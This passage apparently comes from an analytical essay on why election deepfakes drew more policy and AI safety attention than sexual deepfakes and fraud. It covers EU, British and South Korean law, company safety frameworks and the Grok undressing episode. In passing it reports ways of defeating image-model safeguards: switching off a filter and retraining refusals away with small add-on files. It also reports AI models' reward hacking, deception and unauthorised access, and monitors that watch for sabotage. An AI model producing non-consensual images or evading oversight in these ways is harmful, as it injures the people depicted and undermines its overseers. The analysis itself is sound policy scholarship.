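In 2025 Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An amendment that its sponsors later withdrew would have exempted general laws on subjects such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and the use of a person's likeness, but its examples did not include elections. This suggests that the drafters found it easier to agree on protecting children and personal likenesses than on protecting campaigns.

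### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any public website could turn a typed sentence into a convincing picture. The Act is mainly a product safety law that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes strict controls on others, such as AI that screens job applicants, and requires only transparency for a third group, which includes deepfakes. People who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, and companies that build generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it.

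To justify marking AI-generated content, the AI Act's preamble cites misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers, all of which are harms to the people who view it. A perpetrator could have complied with the Act's rule on deepfakes by correctly labelling a fake nude.

In May 2024, a month before the final AI Act, the EU also adopted a directive on violence against women. It requires member states to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm, and they have until June 2027 to comply. European legislators therefore responded to sexual deepfakes through criminal law and did not regulate the companies that make the tools.

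That changed through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law and postpone parts of the AI Act. People then began using Grok to undress women in images that were publicly visible, and the European Parliament and member states added a ban on AI systems that do this while they negotiated the package. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was steering the bill through Parliament.

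The AI Act's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, providing or using AI to generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI output.

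Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU one day after the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites have anonymous owners outside Europe who may not care about a fine.

Britain also started with sexual images. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent, effective January 2024. A 2025 law made it an offence to create one without consent or ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. Ministers brought that offence into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 outlaws AI tools designed to produce CSAM. When Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, Britain had no offence aimed specifically at election deepfakes, so candidates had to rely on a 1983 law against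 false statements about their personal character or conduct.

South Korea's laws offer evidence for both sides of the argument. The country made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2020, more than three years before it banned election deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote. But the election offence carried up to seven years in prison, compared with five for the basic sexual offence. Prosecutors also had to prove that the maker of a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it, which let off people who said they had made it for themselves.

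In September 2024, a month after the scandal over deepfakes in schools, South Korea's National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for sexual deepfakes to seven years and dropped the requirement to prove intent. It also criminalized possessing or watching them, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Legislators had acted on sexual deepfakes early, but they closed these gaps only after hundreds of pupils had become victims.

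### What about fraud?

Rachel Ntow, a postgraduate student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (2025) that regulators have focused on both elections and NCII but neglected organised crime. Her main example is the $25 million fraud at Arup.

The figures for new laws support her, since fraud was not among the three most common subjects of the deepfake laws that American states passed in the first half of 2025. Her estimate of the damage is much weaker. She cites Deloitte for the claim that deepfake fraud cost the United States $12.3 billion in 2023, but the FBI recorded $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime that year, and less than $1 billion from AI-related fraud two years later.

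A lack of deepfake laws also matters less for fraud. Fraud was already a crime, with or without a cloned voice, whereas making a fake nude of a colleague was legal in many places. The hard part is catching a gang in another country or getting the money back. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. That rule helps victims of voice-cloning scams, but no tracker of deepfake laws would count it.

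Ntow wants the AI Act to classify deepfakes used for fraud as high-risk, which would make checks and audits compulsory. Criminals would ignore these requirements, but legitimate voice-cloning companies, whose services some scammers use, would have to comply.

### Did the laws reduce exposure?

In Agora Digital's audit of pornographic deepfakes of national parliamentarians, countries with a specific deepfake law did not have lower exposure than countries without one. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement rather than bad policy. Italy's 2025 offence, for example, applies only if the victim complains, and it targets whoever spread the image but not the site that hosts it or the tool that made it.

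Poor enforcement is a plausible explanation, but the audit cannot distinguish it from several others. The audit took place over five days in July 2026, so it compares countries at one moment rather than before and after a law passed. Countries with the worst problem may have been the first to legislate, which would hide any benefit from the laws. Some laws were less than a year old, and an image from 2022 can stay online long after a country bans new ones.

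The numbers are also small, with only 147 exposed parliamentarians found by the audit in the whole EU. If half of all parliamentarians lived under a deepfake law, and such laws cut exposure by a fifth, one would expect about 59 cases in countries with a law for every 74 in countries without one. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. The test is weaker still because everyone in a country has the same law, which leaves only 27 countries to compare.

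National laws may be the wrong thing to compare, because a website can show an Italian politician to Italian voters from a server in another country. Shortly before Shultz published, the Manhattan district attorney seized eight of the sites in the audit. That ended the exposure of 19 European parliamentarians, about one in eight of those affected, regardless of their own countries' laws. But more than a month after the authorities had seized another large site, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google.

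## How did AI companies and AI safety researchers rank these harms?

The AI safety community mostly did not prepare for election fakes or sexual images. The leading AI companies have published policies under which they would delay or stop work on a dangerous model. These policies mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The companies deal with sexual images and most fraud through rules for users and filters on model output. Those measures can be strict, but none of the five policies compared below requires a company to hold back a model because it makes fake nudes.

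### What counts as dangerous enough

A company with a frontier safety framework names a dangerous ability, decides what level of it would be serious, tests new models for it and adds safeguards when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

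OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. By "severe," OpenAI means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

AI-generated sexual images fit four of OpenAI's five conditions reasonably well. The way an image generator leads to the harm is obvious, and a company can measure how often its model agrees to undress a consenting adult in a test photograph. DeepNude existed before 2021, which counts against novelty, but OpenAI's novelty condition also covers scale and cost, and no earlier tool had posted sexualised images on Grok's scale. Nobody can recall a picture once others have copied it. Severity is harder to judge. Sexual deepfakes have probably already met that condition if lasting psychological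 harm counts as grave injury, but whether it counts is unclear under OpenAI's definition.

Fraud falls far short, since the FBI's total of $893 million in AI-related losses would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach even $200 billion.

Some companies also use a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes similar figures in a draft Anthropic prepared for Congress. The Arup fraud would have had to be 40 times larger to qualify. Thousands of smaller frauds would not qualify, however large their total losses, because the threshold applies to each incident separately. Sexual images usually harm one person at a time, so the same rule tends to exclude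 them.

These documents have not covered election misuse consistently. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger. OpenAI dropped it from the 2025 version as not severe enough, and relied instead on banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. The legal document lists election interference under "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory, sets no risk levels and prefers to monitor models after release.

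Google DeepMind takes manipulation more seriously, at least in its published policy. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company is concerned about models that people could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives this danger its own capability level, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

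Anthropic deliberately limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and deals with its other legal duties in separate documents. Meta's February 2025 framework is an exception on fraud, because its cyber risks include scams that a model runs from start to finish, such as fake romances. xAI's August 2025 framework required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions in tests on subjects such as biological weapons, but it set no equivalent limit for sexual images.

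| Company | Dangers in the framework | Election misuse | Sexual images and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Usage rules; named in the legal document, without risk levels | Usage rules and filters |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons; AI-driven AI research; misaligned models | Usage rules | Usage rules and filters |
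| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI-driven AI research; misaligned models | Partly in the framework | Usage rules and filters |
| Meta (February 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack | Usage rules | Automated scams in the framework; the rest in usage rules and filters |
| xAI (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | Usage rules | Usage rules and filters |

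A company may still address harms that the framework leaves out. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many less severe harms. Some of those protections are also stricter in one respect, since a company bans CSAM on every model but adds the extra safeguards against biological weapons only once a model is capable enough to help.

### Testing, staff and release decisions

The difference is easiest to see in testing. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around a safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and an automated attacker built to match the combined efforts of hundreds of participants. Anthropic declared that goal complete in October. No American company could legally hold such a contest for CSAM, and Kale and colleagues report that developers either test with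 harmless substitutes or avoid the subject entirely. A bounty for getting a model to produce fake nudes of consenting adults would be legal, but no framework calls for one.

The companies also write much more about some dangers than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Staffing is harder to compare, because companies rarely publish how many people work on each risk. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the test results for tracked dangers and advises the company's leaders on release. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. Trust and safety teams usually moderate sexual images, and these teams can shrink quickly. Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in 2024 that after Elon Musk bought X, the company cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and its trust and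 safety engineers by 80%.

The events of summer 2026 show how much a framework can make a company do. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, suffered a breach involving OpenAI's systems. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

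OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the breach, the company paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also stopped one kind of training on its next models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and expanded the software that monitors models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or sabotage. When that software detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

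*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

xAI responded to Grok's sexual images much more slowly. X kept image generation open to non-paying users for 11 days after the company, by its own account, had learned of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since xAI and OpenAI differ in much more than their frameworks, and OpenAI's own models had just given it a fright. Still, xAI had a framework as well, and it was no help because this harm wasn't in it.

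### Three ways to release an image generator

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, in April 2022. The company removed the most explicit sexual images from the training data, blocked requests for sexual content, kept the model on its own servers and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. At first users could not upload pictures with realistic faces, which made it much harder to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude. OpenAI lifted that restriction in September, saying its safeguards had improved.

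As a side effect, the data filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and of "man" by only 6%, because women are overrepresented in sexual images online. OpenAI had to adjust the training to stop the model from generating too few images of women.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, shortly after the leak described earlier. The software came with a filter for sexual images and a licence that banned harmful uses, but anyone could switch off the filter by changing a few lines of code. In November the company removed most adult images from the training data for version 2, but people who wanted sexual images could keep using the first version. Many users disliked version 2's results, and Stability loosened the data filter for the next version.

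Grok ran on xAI's own servers, so the company had all the control that Stability had given up. xAI used little of that control until January 2026. After it began to use more, pictures of people in minimal attire made up a much smaller share of what Grok posted on X. Safeguards on a hosted model can therefore work quite well if the company wants them to, though they sometimes fail even at stricter companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites *Wired* reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis.

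### When the operator won't cooperate

Most safeguards run on the company's computers. One program checks the request, another checks the finished picture, and staff can ban the user's account. None of these safeguards apply to someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves.

A company can also train the model itself to refuse, and a downloaded copy does keep that training. But Kale and colleagues point out that further training easily reverses it. Offenders use free programs with simple menus to train a small add-on file, called a LoRA, which can teach the model one person's face from a few photographs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that people have adapted Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open model, into tens of thousands of variants designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), mostly of women.

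A nudify service is no more likely to cooperate, because it makes money from the pictures a filter would block. Pressure on sites that host models has had limited success. According to Qiwei and colleagues, when CivitAI, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, those models moved to Hugging Face.

Frontier frameworks are also a poor fit for this problem because they apply to the newest and most capable models, on the assumption that danger grows with ability. An image model from 2022 can make a convincing fake nude on a home computer, and testing a 2026 model does not prevent that.

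Some protections work without the operator's cooperation. Developers can leave sexual images out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly effective barrier to making NCII. They could also design models that stop working properly when somebody retrains them for abuse. This research is at an early stage, and Kale and colleagues note that the methods often require training on the harmful material, which is rarely legal for CSAM. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* identifies 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. A nudify site that runs its own model would still struggle to replace the payment processors.

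### The International AI Safety Report and the AI Security Institute

The second *International AI Safety Report* comes closer than the company frameworks to considering these harms alongside the catastrophic ones. Its eight sections on risks take up 51 pages. Scams, extortion, NCII and CSAM together get five pages. Cyberattacks get seven, as do biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control gets eight, the most of any subject.

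Page counts are only a rough guide to priorities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe. They concentrate on "emerging risks" because scientists understand these least. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it favours harms nobody has seen yet. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but counted harm from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence.

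Britain's AI Security Institute has gone further in combining the two. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and mainly tested leading models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025 the government renamed it and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated child abuse images. It is unclear how much of the institute's budget goes to this work.

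### The case for the ranking, and the charge of neglect

People in AI safety justify their priorities mainly by the severity of the harms. A 1% chance that AI helps somebody cause a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh a great deal of more certain harm. But that figure depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, and it would fall to ten if the chance were one in a million.

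A catastrophe may also leave no chance to learn from mistakes, whereas legislators could respond after seeing the first sexual deepfakes. This is a good reason to prepare early for catastrophes. But many legislators took more than five years to respond to the deepfakes, and the harm to the women in them was often irreversible too.

The last argument is that few other people were working on catastrophic risks from AI, while police, hotlines and women's organisations had dealt with sexual abuse for decades. This holds for sexual abuse in general, but much less for technical defences against AI-generated NCII, on which Raza found one paper out of 389.

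Some of the safety researchers' forecasts have started to come true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as examples of serious risk, and says he has worked on AI risks since 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote that year, discussed "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, OpenAI lists reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access among the behaviours that worry it in its most capable models. The Hugging Face breach, an intrusion into a real system, was the kind of incident safety researchers had long warned about. OpenAI's August account gives no figure for the damage, so it is little help in judging whether such incidents will become as destructive as those researchers fear.

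The charge of neglect became prominent in 2023. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because they feared losing control of civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the real harms were already happening, and named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Neither text mentioned sexual deepfakes, so the best-known critics of the safety community's priorities did not rank this harm highly either.

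More recent critics name specific harms. Qiwei and colleagues want AI safety researchers to take on NCII as part of their field. Kale and colleagues argue the same for CSAM, which they say most existing safety frameworks deal with inadequately. According to them, the AI safety community has usually raised the risks of bias, disinformation, bioterrorism, job losses and cybercrime, but has also recognised AI-generated CSAM as an area where AI adds an immediate and measurable risk.

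Whether AI safety researchers gave these harms little weight depends partly on who counts as an AI safety researcher. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed. They found much work on practical problems in existing systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their inputs, and argued that it is wrong to equate AI safety with preventing extinction. The review is good evidence that the field is broader than that, but much weaker evidence that it paid attention to sexual images, because a paper can deal with existing systems without addressing abuse. A search that favours peer-reviewed work will also miss much of what companies and independent safety groups publish.

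Some critics, including the journal *Nature* in a 2023 editorial, say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

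With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect on public opinion. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study how companies, funders or legislators divide their money and staff, which is where most critics think the neglect occurred. The findings on public opinion may not apply there, because people can worry about two risks at once more easily than a company can assign the same engineer to both.

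## Why did attention go to other risks?

Governments, funders and research fields can work on only a few problems at a time, and they often neglect some that do a lot of damage. Political scientists were trying to explain why long before deepfakes existed. Their theories, together with the history so far, suggest at least seven reasons why election fakes got more attention than sexual images and fraud. Most of these reasons sound convincing on their own, so the most useful evidence is evidence that fits one but not another.

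### How a problem gets onto an agenda

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem rises and falls in five stages. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists these stages and tests them. At first, few people other than experts care about the problem. Then something alarming happens and the public enthusiastically demands a solution. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, lose interest and move on to something else. The 1985 study found that organisational activity in government peaked along with public concern or just after it. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority much more than everybody else, as sexual deepfakes do.

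In John Kingdon's 1984 theory, policymaking has three "streams" that mostly develop separately: problems that officials recognise, solutions that specialists have drafted, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Policy changes when someone brings the three together during a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. A school scandal is therefore more likely to produce a law if a legislator already has a bill drafted.

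*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, adds two qualifications from later research. A shocking event doesn't always open a policy window, but it is more likely to if its cause is clear, the public already cares about the subject and organised groups are ready to campaign. A proposal that gets onto the agenda still has to pass, which involves different people and different bargaining.

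Some problems never come up for decision at all. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called this "nondecision-making", which *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defined as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by manipulating a community's values, myths and institutions. They also warned against judging power by recorded successes, because a president who sends Congress only the bills it will probably accept may have little power over it. Similarly, a researcher who expects reviewers to dislike a paper on pornography may never write it, leaving no rejection to count. This makes the theory hard to test, and *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised it for giving little help with empirical work.

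| Explanation | How it would work | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | One fake of a president makes more news than thousands of private cases | Action follows coverage, and a private harm gets attention when it happens to someone famous |
| Memory of 2016 | Russian interference left behind fears and organisations for fighting disinformation | Little activity before 2016, and most where the memory is strongest |
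| National security | Foreign threats have their own committees and budgets | Money and hearings concentrate on foreign fakes |
| Self-interest | Election fakes target legislators themselves | Legislators protect candidates first |
| Gender and status | People treat sexual abuse as private or as pornography, and few victims set agendas | Agenda-setters know about the fakes but say little about the women |
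| Attribution | People blame users and websites rather than AI | Sexual images come under criminal law and moderation, not AI policy |
| Silence | Victims don't report, so there are few numbers | Attention rises when data appear |

### Coverage and the Taylor Swift images

Raza argues that research follows public attention. A single manipulated video of a head of state leads to international reporting, hearings and calls for research proposals, while private cases end up in annual summaries. Raza gives no figures for coverage, but political influence also ranked first in Marchal and colleagues' review of misuse reported in the media, even though sexual fakes vastly outnumbered political ones online at the time.

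The fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024 seem like an ideal test of what draws attention to a risk. The White House called them alarming and said Congress should consider legislation (Sink, 2024, *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*). X blocked searches for her name for two days (Popular Science, *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*). Within a week senators had introduced the DEFIANCE Act, and a Missouri legislator proposed a "Taylor Swift Act" (NewsNation, *What to know about how lawmakers are addressing deepfakes*).

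The Columbia Journalism Review, citing 404 Media, reports that Taylor Swift had been a prime target of sexual deepfakes since 2017 and was one of the first celebrities targeted with DeepNude. Although she was already one of the most famous women in the world, six years of this abuse had not led to a federal law. In 2024, sexual deepfakes of her went viral on a mainstream platform, and this time legislators had bills ready.

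Representative Joe Morelle had introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in May 2023 and used the episode to promote it. A bill to make sharing real intimate images a federal crime dated from 2016, according to *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent the Fake Explicit Images* (2024) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. Within two weeks of the images, Kramer (2024), of the consultancy MultiState, was tracking 55 bills on sexual deepfakes in 23 state legislatures. He wrote that the subject was "already a priority", and bills in Indiana, South Dakota and Utah had quickly passed their first chamber.

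The number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes then more than tripled during 2024, but the number with a law on election deepfakes grew slightly faster. This comparison is an imperfect test of the Swift images' effect, because the fake Biden robocall went out only days before they appeared, and Bloomberg Law's *States Target AI Deepfakes in Taylor Swift Aftermath* (2024) mentions both as recent examples of what legislators wanted to curb. States were legislating on deepfakes of every kind, and the Swift images probably sped up laws that many of them would have passed anyway.

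The images put the DEFIANCE Act on Congress's agenda, but it did not become law. The Senate first passed it in 2024, and the House did not vote on it. In *Deepfakes and Elections*, Shukla (2024) doubted that the act would do much for women without a celebrity's money and status.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which did become law, owed more to school cases than to celebrity ones. One of its best-known supporters was Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her in October 2023. Even so, the president did not sign the act until 19 months after that incident. South Korea toughened its law about a month after its school scandal broke, but it already had a law to amend. School cases also meet Signé's conditions better than celebrity cases do, because it is usually clear who did what, and angry parents are ready to campaign.

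Coverage had much less visible effect on research. Raza's count of detection papers includes one on NCII in 2025 and none in 2024. Papers take time, so the Swift images may still influence research, but celebrity cases had been in the news since 2017. Signé describes a study by Daniel Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress on economic questions but not on ethical ones. The evidence therefore supports salience fairly well as an explanation of when legislators acted, but only weakly as an explanation of what researchers worked on.

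### Russia and the security budget

The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee opened its 2019 hearing on deepfakes by discussing Russia's 2016 hacking. *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023), a short Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites the same operation. It covers propaganda, the blackmail of officials, fake profiles that foreign spies use to recruit sources, and the liar's dividend. It dates the term "deep fakes" to 2017 but does not mention pornography.

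Organisations that fought disinformation also supplied some of the expertise. Watts (2019), in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, listed his affiliations as the Foreign Policy Research Institute and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which former national security officials had helped set up in 2017 in response to Russian interference. *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act* (Sarnoff, 2024) notes that groups campaigning against sexual abuse, such as the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, had long feared what AI might do. But these groups had no equivalent of DARPA to pay for research.

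Memories of the 2016 Russian operation and concern about national security usually appear in the same documents, so their influence is hard to separate. The dates help a little. DARPA's first media forensics programme began before the public knew about the operation, so the research funding can't have started as a reaction to it.

Other countries are a better test of whether memories of past scandals shaped what legislators did. South Korea criminalised sexual deepfakes in 2020, after public outrage over the "Nth Room" case, in which men had run a sexual exploitation ring on Telegram. It acted on election deepfakes only three years later. That suggests legislators respond to the last scandal they remember. Britain fits less well, because Parliament dealt with sexual deepfakes first even though many people there also worried about Russian interference. The memory of Russian interference in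 2016 clearly shaped how American officials talked about deepfakes, but it is less certain whether it changed what they did.

National security is a better-supported explanation. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign deepfakes, with particular attention to Russia and China. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, also requires the director to tell the intelligence committees whenever there is credible evidence that a foreign group is targeting American elections with deepfakes. Another law ordered an assessment of the threat deepfakes posed to service members and their families, including their use in information operations. The Congressional Research Service reports that DARPA requested $18 million for its SemaFor detection programme for 2024,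 $4 million less than the year before.

Some campaigners tried the same argument. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who has been a target of deepfake pornography, told Shukla that this and other gendered abuse online "are national security issues".

State legislatures have no defence budgets or intelligence committees, and they passed more laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. We would expect this if security concerns mattered mainly where security agencies controlled funding and hearings. The explanation is therefore well supported for early federal research funding, although part of it is nearly a truism, since a defence agency will naturally pay for defence. It doesn't explain why no civilian agency spent a similar amount on the people depicted in sexual deepfakes.

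### Legislators as targets

Signé lists "proximity", meaning direct impact on decision-makers, among the factors that help an issue get onto the agenda. Election deepfakes directly affect politicians. AP reported that the altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, was "fresh on everyone's minds" at the 2019 hearing. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of that year's election deepfake bill gave the risk to elections as the reason for it, while Texas didn't criminalise sexual deepfakes of adults until 2023.

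Texas was unusual, however. More states acted early on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes, and Congress, whose members are obvious targets for election fakes, has restricted only sexual images. Politicians' self-interest doesn't explain much here, because it could lead them either to restrict election deepfakes or to leave AI unregulated so they can use it in their own advertisements, as many did in 2026.

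Self-interest is weakest as an explanation for sexual fakes, because legislators are also targets of them. Stephan cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, 42% of whom had come across "extremely humiliating or sexually charged" images of themselves on social media, including some doctored nudes. Asked about abuse in general, one parliamentarian said that if you reacted, everyone replied, "So what? Big deal!" If parliaments took up a harm whenever it affected their members, they should have taken up this one well before the first deepfake.

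Being a target seems to motivate some legislators. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has spoken about seeing a sexual deepfake of herself, sponsored the DEFIANCE Act in the House. But most legislators are men, and women politicians are much more likely than men to appear on the sites researchers have audited. The evidence for self-interest as a general explanation is weak, and self-interest can explain the neglect of sexual fakes only if we consider which legislators they hurt.

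### Gender and status

Feminist scholars argue that people described the problem in a way that hid who was suffering from it. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, calls sexual deepfakes "visual coercion", in which the maker shows that he can make a woman appear however he likes. Mahr builds on Liz Kelly's 1988 idea of a continuum of sexual violence, which runs from harassment to physical assault and includes acts that others dismiss as minor. In Mahr's view, early researchers treated deepfakes as a general problem of authenticity and rarely asked who was targeted and why. That approach misses, for example, that DeepNude's developers trained it only on images of women's bodies.

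If officials regard a fake nude as a private misfortune or a kind of pornography, they may leave it to the victim, the police or a website's moderators. It then never reaches a committee on AI, even if nobody meant to keep it away. *Nondecisions and Power* criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from this sort of general bias. For deepfakes, there is evidence of the bias but not of covert control.

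Some of that evidence is quite direct. For example, the 2018 report does not mention the women in face-swapped pornography. ITIF recalls that critics often blamed victims of revenge porn for having made the pictures. Jankowicz told Shukla that American legislators don't "consider online crimes as real crimes". At the 2019 hearing, the only woman among the four witnesses was the one who brought up the attack on Rana Ayyub. But four witnesses are very few, and the question about revenge porn came from a man, Mike Quigley.

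Legislators had paid some attention to image-based sexual abuse. By January 2024, 48 states had criminalised sharing real intimate images without consent, according to ITIF. In 2022, more than four years after the Reddit forum opened, Congress gave victims of such sharing a right to sue but did not extend it to victims of AI fakes.

Gender also can't explain why deepfake laws so rarely dealt with fraud, which has many male victims. Mahr's claim that women are the overwhelming majority of victims is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which men report AI image abuse more often than women. But those surveys did not yet exist, so officials will have acted on their beliefs about who the victims were.

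There is good evidence of dismissive attitudes, and it is plausible that they made sexual deepfakes a much lower priority, but nobody seems to have tested this. One good test would be to give the same funding panel two similar proposals, one on sexual fakes and one on political fakes, and compare the scores. Another would be to compare committees with different shares of women.

### Who gets the blame

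After sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread, ITIF, which receives money from technology companies, argued that regulating AI would not help. It wrote that mainstream AI services already prohibited such images and that anyone could run the underlying technology at home. It wanted Congress to punish the people who shared them. The White House wanted social media companies to enforce their own rules. Both views treat sexual deepfakes as a matter for criminal law or content moderation, so a plan for AI risk could reasonably leave them out.

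The statutes and the AI companies' policies fit this explanation well, since both are aimed mainly at users. But forbidding users to make an image is different from building a tool that blocks it. According to GZERO Media's *Taylor Swift controversy sparks new porn bill*, Microsoft responded to the episode by closing loopholes in its software that had let users create such images.

The Swift and Grok episodes were both front-page news, so comparing them helps separate the effect of attribution from that of salience. In the Swift case, people made the images with one company's software and posted them on another company's platform, so it was debatable who was responsible. Grok's owner ran both the image generator and the social network. Members of Congress mainly proposed remedies against individuals after the Swift episode, whereas after Grok the EU banned AI systems that undress people and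 Minnesota passed a law against nudification tools. The comparison isn't perfect, since San Francisco had sued nudify sites in 2024, well before the Grok scandal, but it is some of the best evidence that blame affects which kind of law legislators choose.

The question of who is to blame does less to explain why elections came first. Policymakers readily called election fakes an AI risk, even though users make those too and platforms spread them. Raza considers the objection that NCII and scam calls are really problems of platforms, policing and social conditions, and answers that neither could have reached its present scale without tools that ordinary people can use. That answer is reasonable for NCII but weaker for scam calls, because many of them might have worked without a cloned voice.

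### Silence and poor data

Victims of deepfake pornography have good reasons to keep quiet. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that their names or other identifying details often accompany the images, and that the targets are increasingly private people in schools and workplaces. Reporting a fake may lead more people to look for it. Researchers also have trouble seeing the abuse. Jankowicz complained in 2024 that researchers were still losing access to the data they needed.

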